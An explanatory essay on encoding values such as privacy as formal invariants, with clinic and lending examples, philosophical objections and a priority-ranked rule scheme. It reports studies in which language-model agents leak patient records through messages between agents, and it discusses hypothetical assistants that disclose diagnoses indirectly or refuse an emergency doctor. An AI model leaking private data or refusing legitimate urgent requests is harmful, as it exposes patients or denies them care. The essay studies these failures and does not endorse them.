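# Encoding values as mathematical invariants, and showing that the encoding captures the intended values

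## What an invariant is and what encoding a value in one would mean

An invariant is something that stays the same while other things change. Mathematicians and programmers use invariants to prove facts about processes that are too long or too varied to check case by case. For instance, a programmer may prove that a variable never drops below zero, however many steps the program runs. Some researchers now propose using invariants for ethics. They would write a value such as privacy or truthfulness as a precise condition on an AI system, then prove that the condition always holds, or at least enforce it.

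Encoding a value as an invariant is attractive because an invariant must always hold. Training a model on human ratings can make bad behaviour rare, but it may still leave some probability that the behaviour occurs, as Drechsler and Plump point out in *Formal Raising* (2026). They describe a formal invariant as a statement that a particular condition must not be reached within the modelled system. The restriction to the modelled system causes most of the difficulty, because the patients and borrowers the value is supposed to protect are outside the model.

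### States, steps and induction

A state is a description of a system at one moment, such as the values of a program's variables or the activations (internal numbers) of a neural network. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another. *State machines* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls a state reachable if some series of transitions leads to it from the starting state. A state invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state.

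A simplified clinic scheduling assistant has three states. In *idle* it has no patient record in memory, in *open* it has one, and in *leaked* it has passed the diagnosis in that record to someone without the patient's consent. The assistant starts in *idle*, can move between *idle* and *open*, and can never leave *leaked*, because a disclosure can't be undone. A variable called `disclosed` is true only in *leaked*. The claim to prove is that `disclosed` is never true.

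Nobody can check every run, because the assistant may alternate between *idle* and *open* forever. Induction needs only two checks. The first is that `disclosed` is false at the start, which it is. The second is that every step that begins with `disclosed` false also ends with it false. There are two such steps, *idle* to *open* and *open* to *idle*, and both pass. The variable is therefore false after any number of steps, and the assistant can never reach the state *leaked*, although that state is defined. If a programmer adds a transition from *open* to *leaked*, the second check fails at that transition.

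Robert Floyd, a computer scientist at Carnegie Tech, formulated this method as the Invariant Principle in 1967. According to MIT's *State Machines* (2015), a textbook chapter, Floyd's colleague Albert Meyer privately wondered how someone so brilliant could be excited by such a trivial observation, until a series of examples showed him how many programs it could verify.

A condition can be true in every reachable state and still fail the second check. Suppose the assistant has a fourth state, *export*, a maintenance mode from which the only step goes to *leaked*, and no step leads into *export*. The reachable states are the same as before. But `disclosed` is false in *export*, so the induction has to consider the step from *export* to *leaked*. That step makes `disclosed` true, so the check fails. The remedy is to prove the stronger condition that `disclosed` is false and the assistant is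 not in *export*.

*Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) states the general requirement for a safe inductive invariant. The formula must hold in all the starting states, still hold after every transition from a state where it holds, and exclude all the bad states. It may also admit states that the system never reaches, as long as none of them is bad. The word "invariant" can mislead, because some texts use it for a condition true in all reachable states. MIT therefore reserves "preserved invariant" for a condition that every step preserves.

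### Three things that share the name

Proposals for encoding ethics give "invariant" two more meanings. A state invariant is the kind just described. One of the textbook's examples is a reactor whose temperature can vary but never exceeds the threshold for a meltdown.

A symmetry is a change to the input that should leave the judgement unchanged, or change it in a prescribed way. For example, if a lender changes only the name on a loan application, the decision should stay the same. This test compares the decisions on two inputs, whereas a state invariant concerns one system from step to step.

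A conserved quantity is a number computed from a system's state that stays the same as the system evolves. Total energy in a closed physical system is the familiar case, and Abel and colleagues compare it with their own example, the 8-puzzle. Eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame, starting in order except that the 7 and the 8 are swapped. If we read the tiles row by row and count the pairs in the wrong order, no slide changes whether that count is odd or even. A horizontal slide leaves the sequence unchanged. A vertical slide moves one tile past two others, which changes the count by two or not at all. The count is one at the start and zero in the solved position, so no series of moves solves the puzzle.

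Fixing the value of a conserved quantity always gives a state invariant, such as "the count is odd", but a state invariant need not come from a conserved quantity, as the reactor example shows. The differences between kinds of invariant matter for ethics. The clinic's assistant would satisfy a symmetry, treating all patients alike, if it sent every patient's diagnosis to that patient's employer. It could also conserve the number of people able to read a record while replacing the patient's doctor with the patient's employer.

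### From a value to a formula

"Privacy matters" is a value. "Do not disclose a patient's diagnosis without the patient's consent" is a norm, a rule about what someone should do. "The variable `disclosed` is never true" is a formal property, a precise condition that stands for the value. The states it permits, *idle* and *open*, form the safe set. Drechsler and Plump write nearly the same line, "never disclose_private_information", in a notation modelled on one from hardware design, although their reasoner lets higher-priority properties override it.

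Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conceptualising a value, which means saying what it is, from specifying it, which means translating it into norms and design requirements for a particular setting. Informational privacy, for example, has at least three conceptions in the literature. If privacy is secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database to record their decisions. If privacy is contextual integrity, information should flow where the norms of the setting allow, so a patient's doctor may have the data but the employer may not. The app's designers then have to establish those norms before they can build anything.

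People choose these steps rather than deduce them. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) works through a case in which stakeholders interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure, and then turn informed consent into an opt-in that requires explicit permission. Privacy does not logically entail an opt-in. The stakeholders chose that requirement to serve privacy, and others may object to the choice. In another setting, consent may be insufficient or irrelevant.

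The intended value is what the people who commissioned the encoding wanted to be respected, including in cases they did not list. For example, the clinic that wrote the norm about diagnoses was probably thinking of employers and relatives, and may never have considered messages between programs.

### The four links

A successful encoding depends on four links between what people meant and what the system does:

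1. Meaning: the formal property matches what people meant.
2. Grounding: the step from a real situation to the state variables sets those variables correctly.
3. Preservation: the system keeps the property true.
4. Durability: meaning, grounding and preservation all survive changes to the system.

The clinic's rule can fail at each of them.

Suppose the programmers define `disclosed` as "the assistant's final message contains the diagnosis". This definition misses leaks elsewhere in the system. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) audited healthcare systems built from several cooperating language-model agents. They found a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no sensitive data in it, while its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. They also tested 1,000 scenarios with five language models, all from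 2024. In the multi-agent runs, 27.2% leaked sensitive data in the final output, but 68.9% leaked it in the final output, in messages between agents or in shared memory. So 41.7% of these runs leaked data but would pass a check on the final output. The rates may well differ for newer models, but the definition would still miss this kind of leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any sensitive field that the task did not require as a leak, even if it never left the system. A person who thinks of privacy as secrecy from outsiders would count fewer violations, and better software will not settle that disagreement because it is about what privacy means.

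Even if the definition covers every channel, something still has to set `disclosed` to true when a disclosure happens. In a system that deals in ordinary language, this is likely to be another program, perhaps a classifier that looks for the names of illnesses. An employer might ask the assistant why an employee is away, and the assistant might reply that she is on the oncology ward every Tuesday until June. Because the reply names no illness, `disclosed` stays false, even though the employer has learned about her illness. This is a failure of grounding, and Drechsler and Plump concede the same limit in their own framework. Their reasoner works on propositions such as "manipulate_person" and cannot establish that a proposition describes the conversation correctly.

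Control engineers have an exact version of the problem. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) study controllers that work on a compressed description of a physical system, because proofs are easier there. Such a proof is of little use unless it carries over to the real system. To carry a safety guarantee across, they require, among other things, that every real state the encoder maps into the compressed safe set is safe. They also bound the difference between letting the real system take a step and then encoding the result, and encoding first and then letting the compressed model take the step. This difference must stay small throughout the region of interest. Under these conditions, they can transfer forward invariance, the guarantee that a system starting inside the safe set stays inside it, which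 they certify with a barrier function. One of their test cases is two vehicles avoiding a collision.

In the clinic, the condition on the encoder would be that every conversation the classifier marks as harmless contains no disclosure. An engineer can write down the true positions of vehicles and compare the encoder's output with them, but there is no such independent description of disclosure in a conversation, only people's judgement of individual cases.

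Preservation can fail even when the clinic has repaired both the definition and the classifier. Suppose the assistant checks each outgoing message and blocks any that would make `disclosed` true. It then crashes with a record open, and the crash handler sends the contents of memory to the software's vendor. The variable correctly becomes true, but only after the record has been disclosed. The small model omitted this transition from *open* to *leaked*. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) describe the general form of a verification theorem as showing that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The clinic's theorem relied on the assumption that outgoing messages were the only way for data to leave. For systems built on large language models, Drechsler and Plump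 think it unrealistic at present to verify arbitrary internals, and they suggest proving properties of the parts around the model, such as interfaces, tool calls and memory operations.

Last, the clinic fine-tunes its assistant to make it more helpful, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tried this on six language models in *Privacy Collapse*. They wrote 3,000 office-assistant requests, each with two equally effective answers, one in which the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative and one in which it asked the user first. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios about when sharing information is appropriate. Models trained on the proactive answers lost on average 70.2% of their former accuracy, although those answers contained no explicit privacy violation, while models trained on the cautious answers lost less than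 1.5%. Training on real emotional-support and customer-service conversations instead lowered privacy scores by roughly a fifth but changed scores on a standard safety test by at most 2%, so a clinic that repeated only the standard test would have missed the drop in privacy scores.

None of those models had a formal property to begin with, only a learned habit, which decayed. A proved gate around the assistant would not decay in that way. But if the classifier that sets `disclosed` is itself a fine-tuned language model, it could become less accurate at identifying what is private while the proof about the gate remains correct. People's ideas of privacy also change. Van de Poel cites Google Glass, the camera-equipped glasses, which people found intrusive even when they were not recording. Its designers had to consider privacy of physical space as well as privacy of information.

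### What a proof covers

Verification means showing that a system satisfies a formal property. Validation means showing that the formal property matches what people meant. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use two questions from systems engineering, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation. Their use of validation covers the finished system as well as its specification. The narrower definition above is more useful for encoded values because it distinguishes a badly chosen formula from a badly set variable.

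An encoding tracks a value when it agrees with the intended value across the situations the system may meet, including unfamiliar ones. Tracking requires all four links. In the case of the assistant that mentioned the oncology ward, the definition was sound and a proof that `disclosed` never became true would have been valid, but the encoding still did not track privacy.

A proof normally covers only preservation, the third link. It cannot establish meaning because, as Russell and colleagues explain, nobody has separately formalised "beneficial" or "desirable", so there is no second formula against which to prove the first one correct. A proof can extend to grounding when the real situation has its own mathematical description, as it does for the two vehicles but not for a conversation. An ordinary proof does not establish durability either, because it concerns one set of transitions, which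 an update may replace. Evidence on these points has to come from other work, such as interviews with patients, hand-labelled conversations, and fresh tests after each update. Van de Poel recommends building a prototype, watching whether it realises the intended value when people use it as planned, and then trying it in ways nobody planned.

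## Why a formal property can differ from the value it is named after

The clinic's rule forbids its assistant to disclose a diagnosis without the patient's consent. Suppose one of the clinic's patients arrives at a hospital unconscious, and a doctor there asks the assistant for her diagnosis. The patient can't consent, so the assistant refuses. The variable `disclosed` stays false and the proof about it remains valid, but hardly anyone at the clinic would say they meant this by privacy.

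The clinic can add an exception for emergencies. Some philosophers have argued that a rule will always need more corrections like this. An engineer needs to know whether their arguments apply to a single prohibition or only to a complete code of right conduct.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

David Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what someone ought to do. Suppose a survey shows that patients hate it when employers learn their diagnoses. To conclude that an assistant ought not to tell employers, we need a premise that more surveys can't supply, such as that assistants ought not to do what patients hate.

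In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies the point to AI systems that learn values from human choices. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or conformity. They may also have misunderstood the options, or be trying to influence the future system. The recorded choice is the same in every case, so Spizzirri concludes that more records of this kind cannot settle what the system ought to do. Assuming that objective moral facts exist does not help either, because theories differ on what those facts are, and nobody has a method for checking that a specification matches them.

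Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is a good argument against anyone who claims to have derived a property from behaviour alone, but a clinic can still write one. The clinic supplies the missing premise when it decides that its assistant ought to keep diagnoses private. Whether a formula matches that decision is a factual question about the people who made it, and interviews and test cases can help answer it. Hume's gap leaves open only whether the clinic was right to want this. Telling a whim from a commitment is a separate and more ordinary problem, since an interviewer can ask the same person again next month.

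The gap matters more when a network learns the encoding from labelled examples. The "ought" then enters through the choice of who labels them, and a team may make that choice without noticing that it is a moral decision.

### Whether a code can replace judgement

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that a person can know how to act well even though no set of rules states what that person knows. His main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes an action that upsets one person is still right because someone else is entitled to it. A person who merely tends to be gentle would get that case wrong. To be reliably kind, a person must therefore recognise when fairness, or any other relevant virtue, should decide the matter. The clinic faces the same difficulty with the unconscious patient, because a module that checks only for breaches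 of privacy cannot detect that her life is at risk.

McDowell considers someone who tries to write down everything that virtue requires. However subtle the code, he says, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to the person who wrote it. That person need not have changed their mind, because their view never fitted a universal formula. Following Aristotle, he holds that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. If he is right, an accurate generalisation about conduct cannot serve as a state invariant, because a state invariant must hold in every reachable state.

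In McDowell's view, ranking the concerns doesn't solve this problem, because no one can rank them in advance for every situation. When someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend, we might explain the choice by saying that friendship ranks above pleasure. McDowell's explanation is that the virtuous person sees the friend's trouble as the one fact that matters here. A fixed priority ordering among properties, which some reasoners use to resolve conflicts, is a ranking of the kind he rejects.

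McDowell does not prove that codes must fail. He says that codification should seem implausible to "an unprejudiced eye", and he spends most of his effort arguing against one reason to expect a code, the assumption that consistent behaviour must come from a universal principle. He denies that anyone can codify a whole adult moral outlook, so it doesn't follow from his view that every prohibition has exceptions.

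### Features that change sides

Moral particularism goes further and, in its boldest form, holds that there are no defensible moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, sets out the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. The central doctrine is holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason for acting in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against.

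If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that swaps red and blue in my vision, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, even as a weak reason outweighed by other evidence. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against that law.

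The weight given to a signed consent form can also depend on how the signature was obtained. A patient's signature normally counts in favour of sending her record to her employer. If the employer threatened to dismiss her unless she signed, the signature gives no support for sending the record and may be a reason to investigate.

How much trouble this causes depends on the form of the encoding. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes absolute principles, on which every act of some type is wrong overall, from contributory ones, on which a feature always makes an act worse but other features may outweigh it. "The variable `disclosed` is never true" works as an absolute principle. A score that adds a fixed number of points for consent works as a contributory one. It can't represent the threatened patient correctly, because the points for her signature always have the same sign. A neural network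 can let the effect of one input depend on the others, so it can represent the change in sign, and holism alone doesn't rule out every formal representation.

Defenders of principles usually reply by writing the context into the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Similarly, the clinic could require consent that the patient gave freely and with understanding. Particularists say that such a list of conditions is never complete. They hold that no finite account can specify when a feature becomes a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Berker (2007) argues that these two claims together leave particularists without a coherent notion of a reason for action. Hooker argues that particularism doesn't follow even if we grant Dancy's distinction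 between reasons and the background conditions that enable them.

However, holism is consistent with there being some invariant reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Particularists deny that morality depends on having a supply of them. An engineer who wants to enforce one prohibition needs only one feature that is always decisive, and particularists allow that such a feature may exist.

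### Examples that fit more than one rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to extend the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and sees no mistake. The numbers up to 1000 fit both the intended rule and another one. If *n* is the position in the series, the formulas 2*n* and 2*n* + 2 × max(0, *n* − 500) give the same first 500 numbers and differ from then on. However long the list of examples, some other rule will fit it and diverge later.

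A clinic that trains a classifier on labelled messages faces the same problem. If every leak in the training set names the patient's illness, two rules fit the labels perfectly: "the message names the patient's illness" and "the message lets the reader work out the patient's illness". The reply about Tuesdays on the oncology ward distinguishes these rules, but somebody has to think of including it, and there will be other pairs of rules it doesn't distinguish.

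McDowell uses the number series in his case against codification, but he warns against reading it as scepticism. He thinks we are right to be confident that people who have learned to add 2 won't follow 1000 with 1004. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says that this confidence rests on our shared interests, feelings and sense of what is similar to what. We also tend to picture a mechanism in the pupil's mind that guarantees the next step, but this adds nothing, because the evidence for the mechanism is the same finite run of answers.

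That argument is reassuring about human pupils but not about a classifier, because it does not show that a trained network shares people's sense of similarity. Confidence in the classifier requires other evidence, such as results on test cases chosen to separate the rules that its designers can think of. A written formula avoids part of the problem, because a program that computes 2*n* will print 1002 after 1000. The remaining uncertainty is about the programmers, who may have chosen the formula with only a few familiar cases in mind.

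### Properties closed to revision

Spizzirri combines three premises into what the paper calls the specification trap. One is Hume's gap. Another is Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, no utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function gives every state a number and so ranks every pair of states. The third extends the frame problem, which was originally the problem of how a reasoning system works out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In Spizzirri's version, any fixed encoding of values will be a poor fit for situations that the AI system's own operation creates.

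Consent is one of the paper's illustrations. Designers train an assistant to get explicit approval before it acts. The assistant then becomes part of people's lives and builds rapport with them, and they approve things they would never have approved without that rapport. Explicit approval used to go together with freely formed choice, but now people can give approval without choosing freely. The original encoding doesn't distinguish the two because its designers had no need to when they wrote it.

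The paper argues that the three problems compound, because the usual remedy for each depends on something that another premise denies:

- Richer data about behaviour might narrow Hume's gap, but if values are plural, the data will record conflicts that have no resolution.
- A system might respect plural values by keeping several objectives separate, but the objectives themselves change meaning as the system operates.
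- Continual data collection might keep up with those changes, but people express the new data in the old concepts.

Spizzirri concedes that this doesn't prove that every possible fixed encoding must fail. It shows that the known remedies undermine one another.

The argument applies only to closed specifications, which no longer update in response to the process they govern. Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and the concepts through which it interprets values are fixed, even if its weights keep changing. Monthly retraining doesn't make a system open, since it replaces one fixed target with another. Spizzirri accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for "tool systems", which are bounded, built for one task and monitored from outside, but considers closure dangerous for autonomous systems that change the world in which people wrote the specification.

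A state invariant is deliberately closed because a proof needs a fixed formula, so the argument applies to the encodings discussed here. But some of its premises are more relevant to them than others. The clinic's assistant is a tool system. Berlin's pluralism is a problem for anyone who has to rank liberty against equality, but a single prohibition doesn't require any ranking. The extended frame problem does threaten a prohibition, as the consent example shows, although a few examples cannot establish that *every* fixed encoding will fail to match the intended value. "Never send a record outside the hospital network" will probably remain suitable for longer than "be transparent".

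Spizzirri presents the claim as an empirical bet. A closed system that stayed aligned as it gained capability and autonomy would refute it. Spizzirri acknowledges the strongest objection, that "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution. Oversight is also difficult, because whoever monitors an open system needs a standard to judge it by, and that standard could itself become closed.

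### What a partial constraint has to get right

A formal property can be useful without capturing all of morality, or even all of one value. It can fail by forbidding something the value allows, as when the assistant refuses to help the unconscious patient's doctor, or by allowing something the value forbids, as when the assistant mentions the oncology ward. A complete encoding would have to avoid both errors, but a partial constraint has to avoid only the first. Its designers accept that it will miss some violations and rely on training, monitoring or human review to catch them.

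McDowell's and Dancy's arguments leave room for a constraint of this kind, but finding one is hard. The plausible rule "Never tell an employer an employee's diagnosis without her consent" gives the wrong answer when the employee collapses at work and the first-aider, who also works for the employer, asks whether she is diabetic. "Never sell a patient's diagnosis to her employer" avoids this problem but covers much less of what people mean by privacy.

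The designers should then name the property for what it covers. An assistant that satisfies the rule about selling may still give diagnoses to neighbours for free, so a certificate that read "privacy verified" would mislead patients.

### Properties that conflict

Constraints that each look right may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the clinic adopts both "never disclose a diagnosis without consent" and "always answer a treating doctor in an emergency". For the unconscious patient, every option breaks one of these rules. A proof that the assistant obeys both would have to assume that no such patient ever arrives. Dancy's entry makes the general point that if one absolute principle condemns every act of one type, another approves every act of a second type, and some act belongs to both types, then one of the principles must be abandoned. Ordinary moral thought is less restrictive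 because it allows real reasons both for and against the same act.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, a workshop paper, takes the problem of conflict to AI systems with an objective function, which ranks every possible outcome. Eckersley has in mind systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as those that allocate medical resources. The paper draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four conditions that most people find hard to reject:

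1. Quality: there is some equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. Dominance addition: making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living does not make an outcome worse.
3. Inequality aversion: given some well-off people, there is a larger group of badly-off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the same welfare, at any chosen level in between.
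4. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

No complete ranking satisfies all four conditions. In the proof, 100 stands for very high welfare, and 1, 2 and 3 stand for very low positive welfare. Quality requires that some population with everyone at 100 be at least as good as any population with everyone at 3. Raising everyone in that first population to 101 and adding a very large number of people at 1 gives a population that is no worse, by dominance addition. Putting everyone in the enlarged population at 2 is at least as good, by inequality aversion, provided the added group was large enough. Raising them all to 3 is better, by egalitarian dominance. The population at 3 is therefore better than the original population at 100, which contradicts Quality.

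Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't help either, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant if the population grew enormously. Eckersley prefers to leave some comparisons undecided, and proves that a cycle like this one must have at least two. If only one were undecided, the others would decide it by transitivity. When a comparison is undecided, the system could ask a person, do nothing or choose at random, but Eckersley considers none of these options ideal.

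These theorems concern rankings, whereas a safe set only divides states into permitted and forbidden. So they don't count against the rule about selling diagnoses, but they would count against an invariant such as "the system never makes the overall outcome worse", because "worse" implicitly relies on a complete ranking.

Fairness produces a conflict that needs only arithmetic. A lender tests a program on past loans whose outcomes it knows. The program flags the borrowers it expects to default. Four quantities describe how well it does for a group:

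- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that defaulted.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the program failed to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of borrowers who repaid but whom the program flagged.

In a group of *N* borrowers, *pN* default, and the program flags *pN* × (1−FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1−*p*)*N* borrowers who repaid gives the false positive rate:

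FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 borrowers with different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| FNR | 100/500 = 0.2 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

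A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which looks fair to the lender. But among borrowers who would have repaid, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, which doesn't look fair to the borrowers in group A. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their false positive rates must differ unless their base rates are equal or the program never wrongly flags anyone.

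The lender could give up equal false negative rates instead. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 0.05 at the same PPV, the program would have to miss 400 of the group's 500 defaulters, a false negative rate of 0.8. Group B's false positive rate can't rise to 0.20 at that PPV, because 160 wrong flags would require 640 correct ones, and only 200 people in the group defaulted. When base rates differ, no imperfect program can meet a specification that defines "fairness" as all three equalities, and more data won't show which one to drop.

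### What to decide before formalising

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, fixes a few limits and leaves much of the rest to judgement. It is written in prose, which no theorem prover could check, although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation.

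Before anyone writes a formula, the people commissioning it should decide whether the value has a core that they can state as a prohibition. They can test this by collecting cases in which they would want the rule broken. If narrowing the rule a few times leaves no such cases, as with a ban on selling diagnoses to employers, the rule is a candidate for an invariant. If they keep finding new cases, the value is probably better left to judgement. OpenAI's document divides its rules in a similar way. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. Care would be hard to state as a prohibition, since it includes attending to the circumstances of whoever is affected.

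Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec's five values are good but often conflict. The Spec's chain of command explains which instructions apply and how to resolve clashes between them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This settles whose instruction takes priority, but two values can still conflict within a single request, as when a user asks the model to send an angry email that the user may regret. The Spec rejects purely literal obedience here, and it equally rejects a model that "privately decides" what the person really wants. The model may point out that the user will probably regret the email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

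Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the document have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The number series has the same problem, because examples on which every plausible rule agrees cannot show which rule the authors meant. A clinic or a lender should therefore write down its verdicts on the hard cases and name who has the authority to give them. At the lender, someone has to choose which equality to give up and defend that choice to the borrowers it disadvantages.

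The last decision is who may revise the property. If nobody may, it is closed in Spizzirri's sense, and the clinic can't add its exception for emergencies. If the operator may revise it at will, the operator can remove the guarantee whenever it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI writes the Spec itself and has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left the red lines unchanged but moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to a level where they can, though perhaps with little practical effect. In a system with a proved invariant, such a change would alter the formula, and someone would have to prove the new one.

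## Writing values as explicit properties with priorities

Drechsler and Plump propose ranking rules instead of adding exceptions to them as hard cases turn up. When two rules conflict, as the clinic's do over the unconscious patient, the higher-ranked one takes precedence. They call the method Formal Raising because they want the ranked rules to guide a model's training as well as its later choices. So far they have written the program that compares actions and sketched how its results could become training examples.

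### How the comparison works

The designers begin with a table of properties. Each property either has a priority or is hard, meaning no ordinary property can override it. Drechsler and Plump offer the following table as an illustration and expect institutions to write their own.

| Property | Priority | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | Creating substantial danger to human life |
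| Avoiding serious harm | 90 | Causing serious physical harm |
| Non-discrimination | hard | Discriminating |
| Autonomy | 70 | Undermining a person's informed decisions |
| Non-manipulation | 60 | Wilfully distorting someone's judgement |
| Truthfulness | 50 | Deliberately stating believed falsehoods |
| Privacy | 40 | Disclosing private information without justification |
| Commitments | 30 | Breaking explicit commitments, unless a higher principle requires it |

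A separate program, the planner, supplies candidate actions. For each candidate *a* and each property *i* there is a violation predicate, *v*ᵢ(*a*), which is 1 if the action violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. The comparison program adds up the violations at each priority level Π:

V_Π(a) = the sum of vᵢ(a) over the properties with priority Π

It then compares two candidates as follows:

1. If exactly one of them violates a hard property, that one loses.
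2. Otherwise the program works down from the highest priority until it reaches a level where the totals differ. The candidate with fewer violations at that level wins, whatever happens further down.
3. If the totals are equal at every level, the program reports that the table leaves the choice underdetermined. A person can then decide, or the designers can add a property.

The priorities only set an order, so life at 100 is not "twice as important" as truthfulness at 50.

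In the main example, an attacker asks an assistant where someone is. The planner offers two candidates.

| | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|
| Life (100) | violated | satisfied |
| Truthfulness (50) | satisfied | violated |

Neither candidate violates a hard property. The totals differ at level 100, so the program stops there and chooses the lie. Because no rule permits lying to attackers, the program still records a violation of truthfulness, which a reviewer can find later. A written exception would have made the lie look like full compliance.

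The unconscious patient's case has the same result. Silence would cause serious harm (level 90) and disclosure would violate privacy (level 40), so the assistant answers the doctor.

The result depends heavily on which candidates the planner supplies. Suppose an employer asks the clinic's assistant what is wrong with an employee, and the planner offers only "name her illness" and "say that she is healthy". The first violates privacy, which has priority 40, and the second violates truthfulness, which has priority 50, so the assistant names her illness. If the planner adds "decline to answer", which violates neither property, the assistant declines, even though the table of priorities hasn't changed.

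The table and the code also define privacy differently. The table rules out *unjustified* disclosure, but the code's variable `disclose_private_information` is true of any disclosure. If the designers follow the table, someone has to decide whether a disclosure is justified before the comparison starts, even though the ranking was supposed to determine that.

Once properties are ranked, "Never disclose private information" is no longer a state invariant, because the assistant discloses it whenever every alternative is worse. A proof can instead show that the program never chooses a candidate when the planner has supplied a higher-ranked one. The program can guarantee even a hard property only when at least one candidate satisfies it. When none does, the program reports that no admissible action exists.

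### Rules about the order of events

Many rules concern a sequence of actions. For these, Drechsler and Plump borrow from the Property Specification Language (PSL), which engineers use to state how a chip should behave over time. The rule that a dangerous action needs authorisation becomes:

`always (dangerous_action -> authorized)`

The arrow means "only if". Approval has to come before the action, but the formula can refer only to the current state because a separate part of the system sets `authorized` to true once a person has given valid approval. The rule is therefore an ordinary state invariant, and induction can prove it.

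The designers still have to decide when `authorized` becomes false again. If it never does, approval for one transfer of records permits every later dangerous action without violating the formula.

Another of their rules requires help soon after the system detects a threat to life:

`always (life_threat_detected -> next_a[1..2](assistance))`

Drechsler and Plump describe this formula as requiring assistance within a limited window. In standard PSL, `next_a` requires the condition at every step in the window, while `next_e` requires it at only one or more. A system that called an ambulance at the first step and did nothing at the second would therefore satisfy the English description but violate the formula. A reviewer who read only the English would miss this difference, although Drechsler and Plump do say that the precise encoding depends on the version of PSL.

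The ranking also applies to sequences. A monitor checks each sequence against each temporal rule, and its verdicts replace the violation predicates. A sequence in which the assistant keeps a secret and fails to send help then ranks below one in which it discloses the minimum and sends help in time.

### Two consequences of the published table

Drechsler and Plump illustrate hard rules with a mild case, in which a discriminatory option would spare someone a minor inconvenience. Their code also rejects the discriminatory option when the stakes are much higher. Suppose a patient who is bleeding heavily refuses treatment from a doctor because of the doctor's ethnicity. The assistant can reassign the doctor, which discriminates, or keep the doctor on the case, in which case the patient will leave and may die. Only reassignment violates a hard property, so the program rejects it before checking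 level 100. In general, the program ranks an option that endangers life above one that discriminates, however many lives are at stake.

Some hospitals might defend that verdict for this patient, but it may not have been intended as a general rule. The code gives non-discrimination a priority of 80, as if it ranked below life, but that number never affects a decision. If only one candidate discriminates, the hard check decides between them, and if both or neither do, they tie at level 80.

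Marking protection of life as hard too, by changing one `false` to `true` in the code, would reverse the result. Both candidates would then violate a hard property, so the comparison would move to the priority levels, where the candidate that endangers life would lose at level 100.

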